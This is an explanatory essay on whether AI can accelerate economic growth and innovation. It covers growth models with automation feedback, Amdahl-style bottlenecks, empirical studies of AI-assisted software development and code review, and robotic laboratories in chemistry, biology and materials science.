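Analyzing a single improvement leaves out how AI might change the pace of later ones, so Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Part of the economy's output funds research, which produces ideas that make machines better. Better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks, which raises output and funds still more research. Jones and Tonetti call this feedback a flywheel.

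A single number, Φ (capital phi), measures the strength of this feedback loop. When total output rises by 1 per cent, the extra research it pays for eventually raises output per person by Φ per cent. If Φ is below 1, each round of feedback adds less than the one before and growth settles at a steady rate, whereas above 1 each round adds more and growth explodes.

Jones and Tonetti run the model under two sets of assumptions. In the first, the trends in private business since 1950 continue. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, which is 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people.

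| | History continues | Whole economy automates like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Human tasks that machines take over each year, at first | 1.7% | 4% |
| Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth per person at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
| Income per person in 2060, compared with constant growth | 13% higher | Infinite, if machines can do every task |

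The fast case explodes shortly before 2060. In newer results that Charles Jones showed in May 2026, growth in the fast case reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040.

The explosion takes so long because better machines add little at tasks they already do cheaply. Growth comes mainly from machines taking over more tasks. At σ = 0.3, each halving of the tasks left to humans multiplies the limit on output by 2.7. A halving takes about 41 years at the historical pace, which gives growth of 2.4 per cent a year, and about 17 years at the computer industry's pace, which gives nearly 6 per cent. The flywheel has to shorten the halving time before it can speed up growth much, and the last tasks to be automated are those machines do worst.

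If 3 per cent of tasks are never automated, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. But if historical trends continue, growth looks the same for 75 years as it would with full automation, so nobody could tell from the growth figures in 2060 whether an explosion was coming.

A Φ of 0.95 is also very close to the dividing line, and ChatGPT's estimates are too rough to show which side the real economy is on. This matters less than it sounds, because even at 0.95 growth rises towards 19 per cent a year, though extremely slowly. With a Φ of 1.05 and initial growth of 2 per cent, an explosion would take 1,000 years by Jones and Tonetti's rough formula.

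### Why optimists expect more

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' growth forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive.

The blogger Bayesian Investor disputes the pace at which AI will take over work. In July 2026, after hearing Charles Jones speak, the blogger expected growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. The data behind Jones and Tonetti's model end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI systems that can transfer what they learn from one task to another. The blogger predicts that by around 2030 robots will do general physical work about as well as a typical person. Human labour would then no longer be the weak link, and the elasticity between human and machine tasks would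 no longer matter.

If people still did some essential tasks, growth of 30 per cent a year at σ = 0.3 would require machines to take over about 21 per cent of the remaining human tasks every year, which is twelve times the historical rate and five times the computer industry's. Bayesian Investor's main evidence for fast automation is the rapid rise in the length of task that AI can complete, as measured by the evaluator METR. But those are cognitive tasks, and Bayesian Investor extrapolates from them to physical work. Charles Jones cites self-driving cars as a warning, because their development has taken more than 20 years since the driverless race that the American defence research agency DARPA held in 2005.

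The two sides also disagree about which tasks matter. Jones and Tonetti suggest that for several decades people will still calm dementia patients at night, rewire old buildings and run kindergartens. Bayesian Investor replies that by about 2030 AI will be better than people at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and that energy is a more likely limit. This is a fair objection to treating any hard-to-automate job as proof of a weak link. Professional sport, for example, may always need people, but a shortage of athletes wouldn't prevent companies from building factories.

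Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects instead that little in the model is specific to AI. Coey was responding to the January version, but the March version has the same structure. In the model, ideas improve machines at every task together, whereas companies have strong reasons to aim research at their bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti could answer that companies always had those reasons, so the historical pace already includes their efforts. That answer is weaker if AI makes it much easier for companies to target their bottlenecks.

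Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers could grow as fast as companies invest in them. The model can already account for them, because a digital worker is a new kind of machine for doing a task, and Jones and Tonetti treat any new way of doing a task as an improvement in the productivity of machines or people. The main uncertainty is how quickly digital workers would improve and multiply, which we can't determine from the past.

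Jones and Tonetti also assume that ideas keep getting harder to find at the rate Bloom and colleagues estimated, but Coey thinks AI could change this by helping scientists retrieve and recombine earlier work. Jones and Tonetti set φ, the parameter for how past discoveries affect later ones, at −2. If AI raised it to −1, Φ in the historical case would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4 and growth would eventually explode, although the same rough formula still puts the explosion more than a century away. Coey adds that the model has no separate feedback loop in which AI improves AI, which could run much faster than one through the whole economy.

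Finally, Coey questions whether each task must go to either a machine or a person. If people and AI do a task together, AI could make people faster at the tasks that hold up the rest. Jones and Tonetti chose their figure of 0.5 per cent a year for human improvement largely by introspection. Raising it to 2 per cent would directly add 1.5 points to growth. Their historical estimates give little sign that earlier machines had this effect, but earlier machines couldn't discuss a problem with the person working on it.

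Coey admits that proposing these changes is far easier than building a model that includes them. Until someone builds one, Jones and Tonetti's fast case is the better guide to what their framework implies about AI, and their slow case is a guide to what happens if AI is just ordinary automation.

### Can everything be automated and GDP still grow slowly?

In *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, Trammell (2025) questions whether full automation would lead to explosive growth in gross domestic product (GDP). GDP growth is an average of the growth in each good, weighted by how much people spend on it, so cheap code added little to GDP growth in Coey's economy of houses and code.

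In Trammell's example, an economy starts with a single good, whose output grows by 2 per cent a year. Full automation then arrives and makes a second good possible. For 14 years productivity in both grows by 30 per cent a year. People already have as much of the old good as they want at its price, so they put all the extra capacity into the new one, until the old good accounts for only 1/67 of spending. After that, output of the old good doubles every year, while output of the new one stays constant. GDP then grows by 100 per cent divided by 67, or about 1.5 per cent a year, which is slower than before automation even though everyone is far better off.

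The usual Baumol effect comes from existing goods that are slow to improve. Trammell argues that new goods could keep GDP growth down even after machines can make everything. In a comment on Trammell's post, Jess Riedel objects that this is still essentially the Baumol effect. Riedel gets the same slowdown when the new good is available from the start and nothing is automated, so the slowdown comes from what people want, which there is little reason to think AI would change. Riedel expects fast GDP growth as long as some people have unlimited demand for things such as exploring other galaxies.

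Trammell's example shows what could happen, but Trammell doesn't consider it a strong reason to expect slow growth. Jones and Tonetti's model has only one final product, so it can't produce this result. They experimented with new varieties of goods but left them for later work. The example is a reason to measure innovation by counting medicines or working products, since a large increase in either might barely show up in GDP.

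### Is the elasticity really below one?

These models are pessimistic almost entirely because they set σ well below one. At σ = 1 or above, infinite productivity at a single task would make output infinite. Jones and Tonetti base their value of 0.3 on studies of how readily companies substitute machinery for labour. Gechert and colleagues reviewed many such studies and argue for an average of 0.3, while two more recent studies found 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as upper limits on σ, because a company that buys more machines can also give them new tasks, which makes machines and labour look easier to substitute for each other than the tasks are.

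A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of income paid for computing rose only from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent during the boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 per cent. The share should have soared if computing could easily replace everything else, so this also fits an elasticity of substitution below one. But these computers could do only some tasks, and AI that could do most human work might not follow the same pattern.

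There is less evidence for research. Jones and Tonetti assume that research uses the same mix of inputs as everything else, so they give it the same elasticity without estimating it separately. Benjamin Jones's figure of 0.5 for research is based on teams of people. If machines take over 1.7 per cent of human tasks a year, growth from automation is 2.4 per cent a year at an elasticity of 0.3 and 3.4 per cent at 0.5.

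Neither figure measures substitution between the stages of an innovation pipeline. Substitution must be close to zero for a single medicine, because a company can't make up for a missing safety trial by inventing more molecules. It should be higher across a whole economy, since investors who find medicines too slow to test can fund software or materials instead. That would sustain innovation overall, but it wouldn't help patients waiting for the medicine.

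## Can work be reorganised so that the slow stage matters less?

The shares in Amdahl's formula describe how project time was divided before automation. If testing takes 60 per cent of a project today, that is partly because engineers decided how much to test when designs took a lot of work to produce. Once AI makes designs easy to produce, engineers may choose a different amount of testing, and the 60 per cent would no longer set a limit. This is the main reply to Amdahl's law, and computer engineers were making it by the 1980s.

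### Four ways to rearrange the work

The simplest change is to do more of the fast work in the same time. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported results from a computer with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories. Three engineering simulations spent between 0.4 and 0.8 per cent of their time on steps that had to run in sequence. By Amdahl's formula, such programs should run only about 110 to 200 times as fast on that machine, but the Sandia team made the simulations larger and reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021. People with a faster computer usually ask for a finer grid or more time steps and let the program run as long as before, while the sequential steps hardly grow.

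Let q be the share of the new running time that goes to sequential steps, and N the number of processors. A single processor would need q + (1 − q)N to do the same enlarged job, so:

scaled speedup = q + (1 − q)N

Suppose a ten-month project is half data analysis and half a laboratory experiment, and AI makes the analysis ten times faster. If the team does the same analysis as before, the project takes 5.5 months, a speedup of 1.8. If the team instead still spends five months on analysis, it gets ten times as much analysis done. The project still takes ten months but includes work that would previously have taken 55 months, a scaled speedup of 5.5.

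The two laws don't contradict each other. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* explains that Gustafson measures the sequential share on the new machine, while Amdahl measures it on the old one. In the enlarged project, the experiment accounts for 5 of the 55 old months, or 9 per cent, and Amdahl's formula with that share also gives 5.5. The larger speedup is useful only if someone wants the larger job. Halving both the grid spacing and the time step of a three-dimensional simulation takes 16 times as much computing, so 1,024 times as much computing gives a grid less than six times finer. Enlarging the job can raise the quality or quantity of a pipeline's output, but it doesn't reduce latency, so the project still takes ten months.

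Running steps at the same time shortens latency. Suppose a team has ten designs, only one of which works, and each test takes six months. Testing them one after another, the team finds the right one after 5.5 tests on average, or 2.75 years. Testing all ten at once takes six months but requires 4.5 more tests on average. Fast design work makes this practical, because the team can have all ten ready on the first day. It can also prepare a follow-up for every likely result and start the right one as soon as the result comes in. Neither approach works if nobody can guess the next design until the previous test is over.

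Plentiful fast work can also replace some of the slow work. Suppose engineers spend two months on simulations and then build ten prototypes, which take a month each. If the simulations become ten times faster and nothing else changes, the project shrinks from 12 months to 10.2. But the engineers could instead run ten times as many simulations in the same two months and perhaps learn enough to build only two prototypes, which would shorten the project to four months. Similarly, better drug candidates could need fewer trials. The gain from such substitution depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of work. With two equally important inputs, a hundredfold increase in one raises output tenfold at an elasticity of one, but less than twofold at an elasticity of one half.

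Finally, a team can drop slow steps that were worth taking only when other work took longer. Suppose a design meeting takes ten hours of people's time and, one time in five, catches a mistake that would have wasted 100 hours of programming. It saves 20 hours on average, so it is worth holding. If AI cuts the wasted programming to ten hours, the meeting still takes ten hours but saves only two on average, so the team can drop it. The meeting would still be worth holding if the mistake would injure a customer, because AI has not made injuries less harmful.

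### The electric factory

The best-known historical case is the electrification of factories. According to History News Network, the economic historian Paul David used it in his 1990 paper "The Dynamo and the Computer" as a guide to what computers might do. In 1900, about 20 years after the first power stations, there was little sign that electricity was making business more efficient.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor, and belts carried the power down to the machines. As Devine describes in *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, no matter how few machines were in use, and a single breakdown could stop the whole factory.

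Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electric motors in 1883. At first they put a motor where the engine had been. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old system of belts and pulleys. Later, they gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. In the 1920s they began to put a motor on every machine, so they could place each machine wherever the flow of work required.

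Productivity began to grow faster at about that time. Output per hour worked in American manufacturing grew by 1.3 per cent a year before 1919 and by 3.1 per cent a year afterwards. Output per unit of capital had halved between 1879 and 1919, but rose by half in the next ten years. New management methods and the economic conditions of the 1920s helped, so electricity can't account for the whole change. Still, an engineer who applied Amdahl's reasoning in 1890 would have said that electricity could save a factory no more than it spent on power. Devine collected the views of engineers and factory owners of the period, who agreed that motors saved energy but thought better factory organisation mattered more.

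It took about 40 years partly because early motors were weak and steam stayed cheaper in large plants for some time. David's main explanation, quoted in *The Dynamo the Computer and ChatGPT*, is that it didn't pay to replace "still serviceable manufacturing plants" designed for steam or water power. An owner could replace an engine with a motor in an existing building, but the large gains required a different layout and often a different building. Some older plants were still turning their overhead shafts with electric motors in the 1960s.

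### What happened when AI wrote the code

A software company has no building to replace, so it should be able to reorganise much faster. Its work also follows a clear sequence of stages, with records of each. That makes software the best current test of whether people can work around a slow stage.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a medium-sized company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The measure of output was the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally check before they are added. Using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, the study compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI. It used developers whose AI use had not changed to account for other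 changes at the company.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. They also got larger, so developers had not simply split the same work into smaller pieces. In their main estimate, He and colleagues attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI use. The rest of the doubling coincided with changes that affected everyone at the company. The size of AI's effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

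Review then became the bottleneck. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its previous level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

Multiplying the volume by these shares shows that people commented on about 1.7 times as many changes as before. The number of reviewers grew by a similar factor, so careful human review got little or no faster. If the company had kept the old level of care, it could have handled about 1.7 times the old volume of changes instead of 3.1 times. It handled the rest by letting AI review most changes and letting people approve many without comment. Changes that got a careful human review moved more slowly than before. The slowest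 tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to merge in 2026, compared with about 63 before the volume rose.

The share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat or fell slightly. Developers were about 5 percentage points more likely to submit a repair within a week of an AI-written change than within a week of another change, but they were also about 5 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general, not just with fixing mistakes. These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence that human review was unnecessary, because many defects never lead to a revert and reverts don't measure how hard the code will be to maintain. Review also teaches colleagues how a program works, and a company may not notice for years that it is losing this knowledge. AI reviewers may also miss the same problems as the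 AI that wrote the code. Wang warns that different AI systems can share training data and mistaken assumptions, so running a flawed check through several of them adds little confidence.

The company was also an unusually favourable place for AI. It set no limit on spending for AI tools, and about half of its 1,000 code repositories (the stores that hold a program's files) were recent. AI raised output by 44 per cent in repositories created since 2022. The estimate for older ones was 12 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero. These older repositories resemble the steam factories that were still serviceable when electric power arrived.

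Data from elsewhere suggest that review has mostly become less thorough rather than less common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, the same as in early 2024. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8 percentage points lower, although this gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor. But for both kinds, reviewers wrote only about half as many comments per thousand lines of code as in early 2024. Among developers running fleets of AI agents, the rate of human review was already only about 50 per cent before such agents existed, and it then fell below 30 per cent.

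### From code to finished software

After a change is merged, more work remains before it reaches users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest website for sharing code, through every stage from writing lines of code to releasing a new version. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from exactly a year earlier, because many developers from the same year were probably using AI in private, which would have made the comparison unreliable.

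The first tools, from 2022, only completed the line a developer was typing. From 2025, AI agents could write and edit code under a developer's eye. These are the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

| What developers produced | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% |
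| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Agents that work unsupervised added another 34 per cent to commits. Together, the three generations of tools added about 180 per cent to commits and 30 per cent to releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. The model best fits the autocomplete results with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 and a weight of three-quarters on the previous stage's output. With those values, even an infinite supply of one stage's output would raise the next stage's output by at most 59 per cent. Over the five steps from lines of code to releases, infinite code would raise releases by less than 10 per cent, which autocomplete had already achieved. Supervised agents did better because they also assist with later stages,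 such as summarising changes for a reviewer, which helped more than writing still more code.

The model holds human effort at every later stage fixed, whereas a company would move people from writing code to checking it. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call the model highly stylised. They also fit its two parameters to only five numbers.

The figure of 30 per cent for the gain in finished software may be too low, because it counts releases and not what is in them. A developer who brings out a new version every month may now put twice as many features into it, which would be a Gustafson effect that the count misses. The study also followed developers for only 30 weeks, so it may have missed releases that came long after the code was written. It covers public projects and the tools of 2022 to 2025, and more capable agents have since taken on more stages of the work. On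 the other hand, Demirer and colleagues found no sign of extra value in the app stores. The number of new iPhone apps roughly doubled to about 100,000 a month by April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not grow.

The two studies' results are consistent. The company doubled its code output by changing the rules for the next stage, whereas most of the GitHub developers were individuals who had new tools but whose later stages had changed much less. Neither study shows that users got twice as much useful software.

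### Work that resists

Some people think a part of the work will always resist reorganisation. In Liang's model of a "novelty bottleneck", a task consists of many small decisions. Some are routine, and the AI gets them right by itself. Others are novel, in the sense that the AI can't predict what the person wants, so the person has to say. People must also divide up the work, check the results and correct mistakes:

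human effort = (novel share + checking + correcting + dividing up) × number of decisions

A better AI reduces the human effort needed per decision, but doubling the size of a task still doubles the total human effort. In one of Liang's simulations, where 30 per cent of decisions were novel, a more capable AI that caught most of its own mistakes reduced human effort from 0.84 to 0.36 units per decision. Even a perfect AI would leave 0.3 units, because people would still have to say what they wanted in the novel decisions.

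Liang acknowledges that this result follows almost directly from the assumptions. The bracket can also shrink a great deal. If an AI gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, a person has to check about every 22 steps to keep each stretch of work 80 per cent reliable. At 99.9 per cent, a check about every 223 steps is enough. And if the AI learns from each answer during the task, so that its chance of needing help is inversely proportional to the number of decisions already made, a person has to help with about seven of 1,000 decisions instead of 300. Liang considers this kind of learning the most likely way for the model to fail.

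The word "novel" also covers two different kinds of hard-to-predict decision. Some are matters of taste, such as how a product should look, and a person has to make them. Others are hard to predict because nobody knows the answer yet. If a computer can check the answers, an AI can try thousands and keep the one that works, so the person only has to state the goal. Liang accepts that automatic checks let an AI correct itself but still assigns much of the novel part to people, which is too pessimistic for problems whose answers a computer can check.

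Chip design has a different obstacle, because the last stages are physical. Wang gives an invented example of a design change that takes 100 units of time: 20 to write, 10 to coordinate and review, and 70 to test and verify. Writing it 20 times faster reduces the total to 81, a speedup of only 1.23. But most of the 70 units may be spent repeating tests of parts that the change didn't affect. If engineers can show that only a quarter of the earlier tests need repeating, and spend 4 units on keeping track of this, the total falls to 32.5 and the speedup is 3.1. This is the fourth mechanism, dropping steps, and here it saves far more time than faster writing. If the change affects everything, all the tests have to be repeated, and the record-keeping raises the total to 85. A one-line edit can alter the timing of signals across a whole chip, so engineers can't tell from the size of an edit how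 many tests they need to repeat. Nobody has yet measured how much testing real projects could safely skip.

Once a chip is designed, manufacturing it took about 12 weeks on average in 2021, and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced chips. Nvidia, TSMC and Synopsys have made some of the calculations for the factory's stencils 40 to 60 times faster, but the silicon still has to go through the same physical steps. In Wang's middle scenario for about 2027 to 2031, also built on assumed figures, a purely digital design block is finished 1.83 times as fast, and a manufactured, tested chip 1.47 times as fast.

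But a chip often has to go through the factory more than once. In a 2024 industry survey, respondents reported that only 14 per cent of chip projects succeeded with their first silicon. If each of the other 86 per cent lost 30 weeks to a second attempt, the average loss across all projects would be about 26 weeks. If more checking by AI halved the failures, then even with factories running no faster, the average project would finish 13 weeks sooner, which is slightly more than the time it takes to make a typical chip. Wang thinks avoiding repeats may matter more than any other speedup, though there is no evidence yet that AI agents prevent them.

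### Which slow steps can go

Whether people can eliminate a slow step by reorganising work depends mainly on why the step exists. Factories shared one engine among hundreds of machines because engines were expensive, and programmers held long design meetings because rewriting code was expensive. Steps like these can go once those costs fall, although somebody has to notice and redesign the work. Other steps supply something that no amount of cheap work can, such as confirmation that a chip runs at the required speed, or a customer's decision about what to buy. People can take these steps less often or do several at once, but each one still takes as long as before.

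How hard it is to undo a mistake also matters. Suppose a one-day check lowers the chance of failure by 5 percentage points. If a failure means waiting 12 weeks for a corrected chip, the check saves a chip designer more than four days on average. A web company that can withdraw a bad change in ten minutes saves half a minute, so it does better to skip the check and watch for trouble, unless the change could leak customers' data before then. The company studied by He and colleagues could let AI approve code partly because reverting it was easy.

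Most stages of an innovation pipeline combine steps that people can redesign with steps that they can't. A clinical trial includes paperwork and recruitment, but also months of waiting to see what a medicine does to the body. The total time of a stage is therefore a poor guide to how far AI could shorten it. A better way to estimate this is to list the steps within the stage and ask whether people would still take each one if thinking, writing and computing were almost free.

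## Can AI speed up laboratory experiments and manufacturing?

Physical work is slow for three main reasons. People have to weigh powders, pipette liquids and carry samples between instruments. They need equipment, which somebody has to buy or build, and they often have to queue to use it. And some processes, such as cell growth and battery aging, take time however the work is done. Robots can take over the handling, and spending more money can shorten the queue, but neither makes cells grow faster. To save that time, a laboratory has to run many experiments at once, find an earlier sign of the result, or manage without the experiment.

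It isn't always obvious whether biology or logistics is slowing an experiment down. Blekhman describes a San Francisco company, Capable, whose laboratory goes from AI drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its platform designs drugs with AI. To save time, the company built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept vets on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speedup came from rebuilding the laboratory and not from AI. That seems right, and if so, much of the delay that looked biological was time spent waiting for people and rooms. Some biological delay remains, since mice with certain diseases show nothing useful until they have aged.

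### Faster tasks and shorter projects

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, collected 20 reported speedups from 16 publications. Some of the examples in their review are:

| Task | Usual time | Time with AI or robots | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a set of 20 compounds | 120 hours | 72 hours | 1.7 |
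| Engineering a protein | 6 to 12 months | 6 months | 1 to 2 |
| Sintering (baking) a material | 2 to 6 hours | 10 minutes | 12 to 36 |
| Running 688 chemistry experiments | Half a day each | 8 days in all | About 40 |
| Finding which genes differ in activity between samples | 10 to 12 hours | 5 minutes | 120 to 140 |
| Writing an encyclopedia article | 10 to 40 hours | 8 minutes | 75 to 300 |

The sintering figure shows that a different method can sometimes greatly shorten a process whose duration seems fixed. The figure for the 688 experiments measures throughput. The robot finished 86 experiments a day because it handled 16 samples in parallel and worked through the night, but no single experiment became 40 times shorter. The result also depends on the baseline, which was two experiments a day by hand. *Infrastructure First* (2026) estimates that a chemist can rarely do more than about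 ten reactions a day, and against that baseline the robot was less than nine times as fast.

Speeding up a task may not shorten the whole project much. One cloud laboratory, which runs experiments that scientists order remotely, reported producing data in 24 hours instead of three months. That is 90 times as fast, but the time to publication only halved, from 1.96 years to one. The protein project in the table took six months, partly because of shipping. Its researchers thought continuous operation could cut that to one or two weeks.

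Hebenstreit and colleagues apply Amdahl's law to a 36-month project with 24 months of mental work, 9 months of laboratory work and 3 months of waiting for biological processes. They assume no technology can shorten the waiting. They think current AI can double the speed of the mental and laboratory work, which would shorten the project to 19.5 months. They also imagine a more capable AI that does mental work 100 times as fast and laboratory work 25 times as fast. The project would then take 3.6 months, a tenfold speedup, and waiting would account for 83 per cent of the time, up from 8 per cent. If all 12 months outside the mental work were waiting, the same AI would make the project only three times as fast.

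The factors of 100 and 25 come from the best results on particular tasks, so applying them to a whole project is speculative. The 24 months of mental work also include ethics approval and journal review. In one study, peer review took 17 weeks, although each reviewer spent only about six hours on a review. Faster reviewing alone would not remove the rest of the wait.

Eight senior biomedical researchers compared these factors with projects they had led. Seven thought the figure for running experiments was too high. One pointed out that drawing blood from 200 people takes a certain amount of time, and another had needed to measure an effect three months after treatment. All eight thought that other scientists' ability to absorb new tools would be at least a moderate limit. The group was small and judged by past projects, and the review excluded, by design, the possibility that simulation could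 replace experiments. It is therefore a better guide to how fast today's methods could become than to how fast biology could advance with different methods.

### How a self-driving laboratory works

A self-driving laboratory, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains, combines automated equipment with software that uses each result to choose the next experiment. It works in a loop:

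1. Propose: the software picks an experiment and turns it into instructions for the machines.
2. Make: robots mix the ingredients and carry out the reaction.
3. Measure: instruments test what came out.
4. Update: the software revises its predictions and starts again.

Many laboratories use Bayesian optimisation to choose experiments. A statistical model predicts the result of each experiment not yet done and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The software then picks experiments that look promising or are likely to be informative.

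The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, one of the best-known automated laboratories, makes inorganic materials. Robots mix powders, bake them in furnaces and scan the product with X-rays, which scatter in a pattern that depends on how the atoms are arranged. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) reports that the laboratory works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. But a jammed rack or a spilled sample can still stop everything until a graduate student, alerted at home, looks through the cameras and tries to fix the problem.

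A single speedup figure such as "100 times" can mix the gain from robots doing more experiments by working all night with the gain from software choosing experiments well enough to need fewer. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) warns against combining the two into one acceleration factor because they need different baselines. The two gains can also conflict, because the software needs the last result to choose the next experiment well, but keeping the robots busy requires starting many experiments before any results are in.

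The A-Lab's first major paper, in 2023, also showed that automated experiments can outpace the checking of their results. After outside scientists questioned the paper, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand in *Author Correction*. They confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes but found the X-ray evidence alone inconclusive for the other four. They also explained that "new" materials had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the corrected result as 36 compounds from 57 targets in 17 days, which is still fast.

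### Thirty-six thousand protein recipes

A more recent experiment connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The aim was to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins using the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the system tested 36,000 recipes in six months. The best one made a standard test protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best published recipe, and yielded 27 per cent more protein per litre.

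In the main experiment, GPT-5 designed 480 plates with 384 small wells each, and only two had fundamental flaws. On one, a unit conversion error left every well with nothing but two sugars. The error rate of 0.4 per cent is low partly because software checked each design before the robots ran it. GPT-5 produced twice as many designs as the team needed because some failed the check.

Besides loading the machines, people wrote the robots' protocols and changed the stock solutions when identical wells gave very different results. Halfway through, they improved the DNA and the bacterial extract, and gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the recipe it was trying to beat. Costs fell sharply after these changes, but the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Smith and colleagues also took the $698 figure from the earlier paper instead of remaking that recipe in their own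 laboratory.

Each reaction normally took 20 hours, so testing one recipe at a time would have covered only about 220 in six months. The experiment instead ran six rounds of up to 146 plates each. Six 20-hour incubations add up to five days, so the reactions don't explain why the project took six months. Plates also had to wait for instruments, and when the laboratory was busy, some stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours.

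Automation also changed what the laboratory spent most on. Smith and colleagues say that most of the cost of experiments in such a laboratory comes from ingredients and disposable supplies, not staff. OpenAI likewise says that robots can run thousands of reactions in the time a human team might run dozens, so the price of ingredients becomes the limit. This is the Baumol effect inside one laboratory, and it gave the team a good reason to look for a cheaper recipe.

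### Building the robots' laboratories

Robotic laboratories can reduce delays in experiments, but they take time to build. A self-driving laboratory takes years to build but then runs "like a Ferrari", according to the chemist Alán Aspuru-Guzik, quoted in *Must Go Faster* (Ball, 2026). Carnegie Mellon University's laboratory has 60,000 square feet of space and more than 80 major instruments, according to *The convergent laboratory* (2026). A Shanghai laboratory that links AI calculations directly to robots opened in June 2026. *Zero Human Intervention* (Li Yali and Wang Chun, 2026) reports that construction of a second phase of nearly 3,000 square metres had begun by July and should finish early in 2027.

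A new building adds capacity only for the experiments its machines can do. R&D World reports that in tests of AutoLabs, a system that turns a chemist's request into instructions for a robot, the robot fully carried out two of five experiments. Hebenstreit and colleagues note that automated laboratories suit exploratory research less well, because scientists often change direction and the machines are hard to repair from a distance. A laboratory that runs the same assay every day can recover the cost of its robots much sooner than one that does something different each week.

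### What became of the predicted crystals

AI has already predicted far more new materials than laboratories can quickly make. Google DeepMind (2023) announced that its GNoME system had found 380,000 crystals that should be stable, and that outside laboratories had independently made 736 of its predicted structures. At the A-Lab's pace of 57 targets in 17 days, trying all 380,000 would take one laboratory about 310 years, or a hundred laboratories about three years.

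Few of the crystals may be worth the effort, though. In 2024, Cheetham and Seshadri assessed whether GNoME's structures were new, could be made and would be useful. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that the overwhelming majority failed at least one of these tests. Li and Wang divide 736 by 380,000 to get a verification rate below 0.2 per cent, but this is a poor measure of success because the laboratories had not set out to test GNoME and the count is from 2023.

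Later projects have concentrated on choosing better candidates. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (Prein, O'Leary and colleagues, 2025) searched GNoME and two other databases for crystals that a laboratory could probably make. In three days of experiments, the team tried to make 16 and succeeded with 7. In another project, MIT researchers generated millions of candidates for materials with unusual quantum properties and made two. Mingda Li, one of the researchers, defends making so few in MIT's *New tool makes generative AI models more likely to create breakthrough materials*, saying that "we just need one really good material."

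That is a fair response to the objection that many predicted crystals have never been made, but it depends on how well the software selects candidates. *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) still names the lack of experimental validation and real-world use as the field's most important problem. It suggests training a model to identify which compounds have a workable recipe, so that "paper crystals" can be filtered out.

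### From a candidate to a factory

Commercial searches can be quick. AEI (2026) reports that the AI company CuspAI and the Finnish chemicals company Kemira screened 300 trillion possible structures and had 20 validated candidates after six months.

Its chemists would first need a way to make the substance reliably from affordable ingredients. Robots are becoming good at this work, which is called process chemistry. In *The Mobile Robotic Process Chemist*, Brass, Veeramani and colleagues (2026) describe a robot they built whose reactions matched a human chemist's in yield and purity. From its timings, they estimate that it could run 12 times as many reactions a week as a person if it worked around the clock with several reactors.

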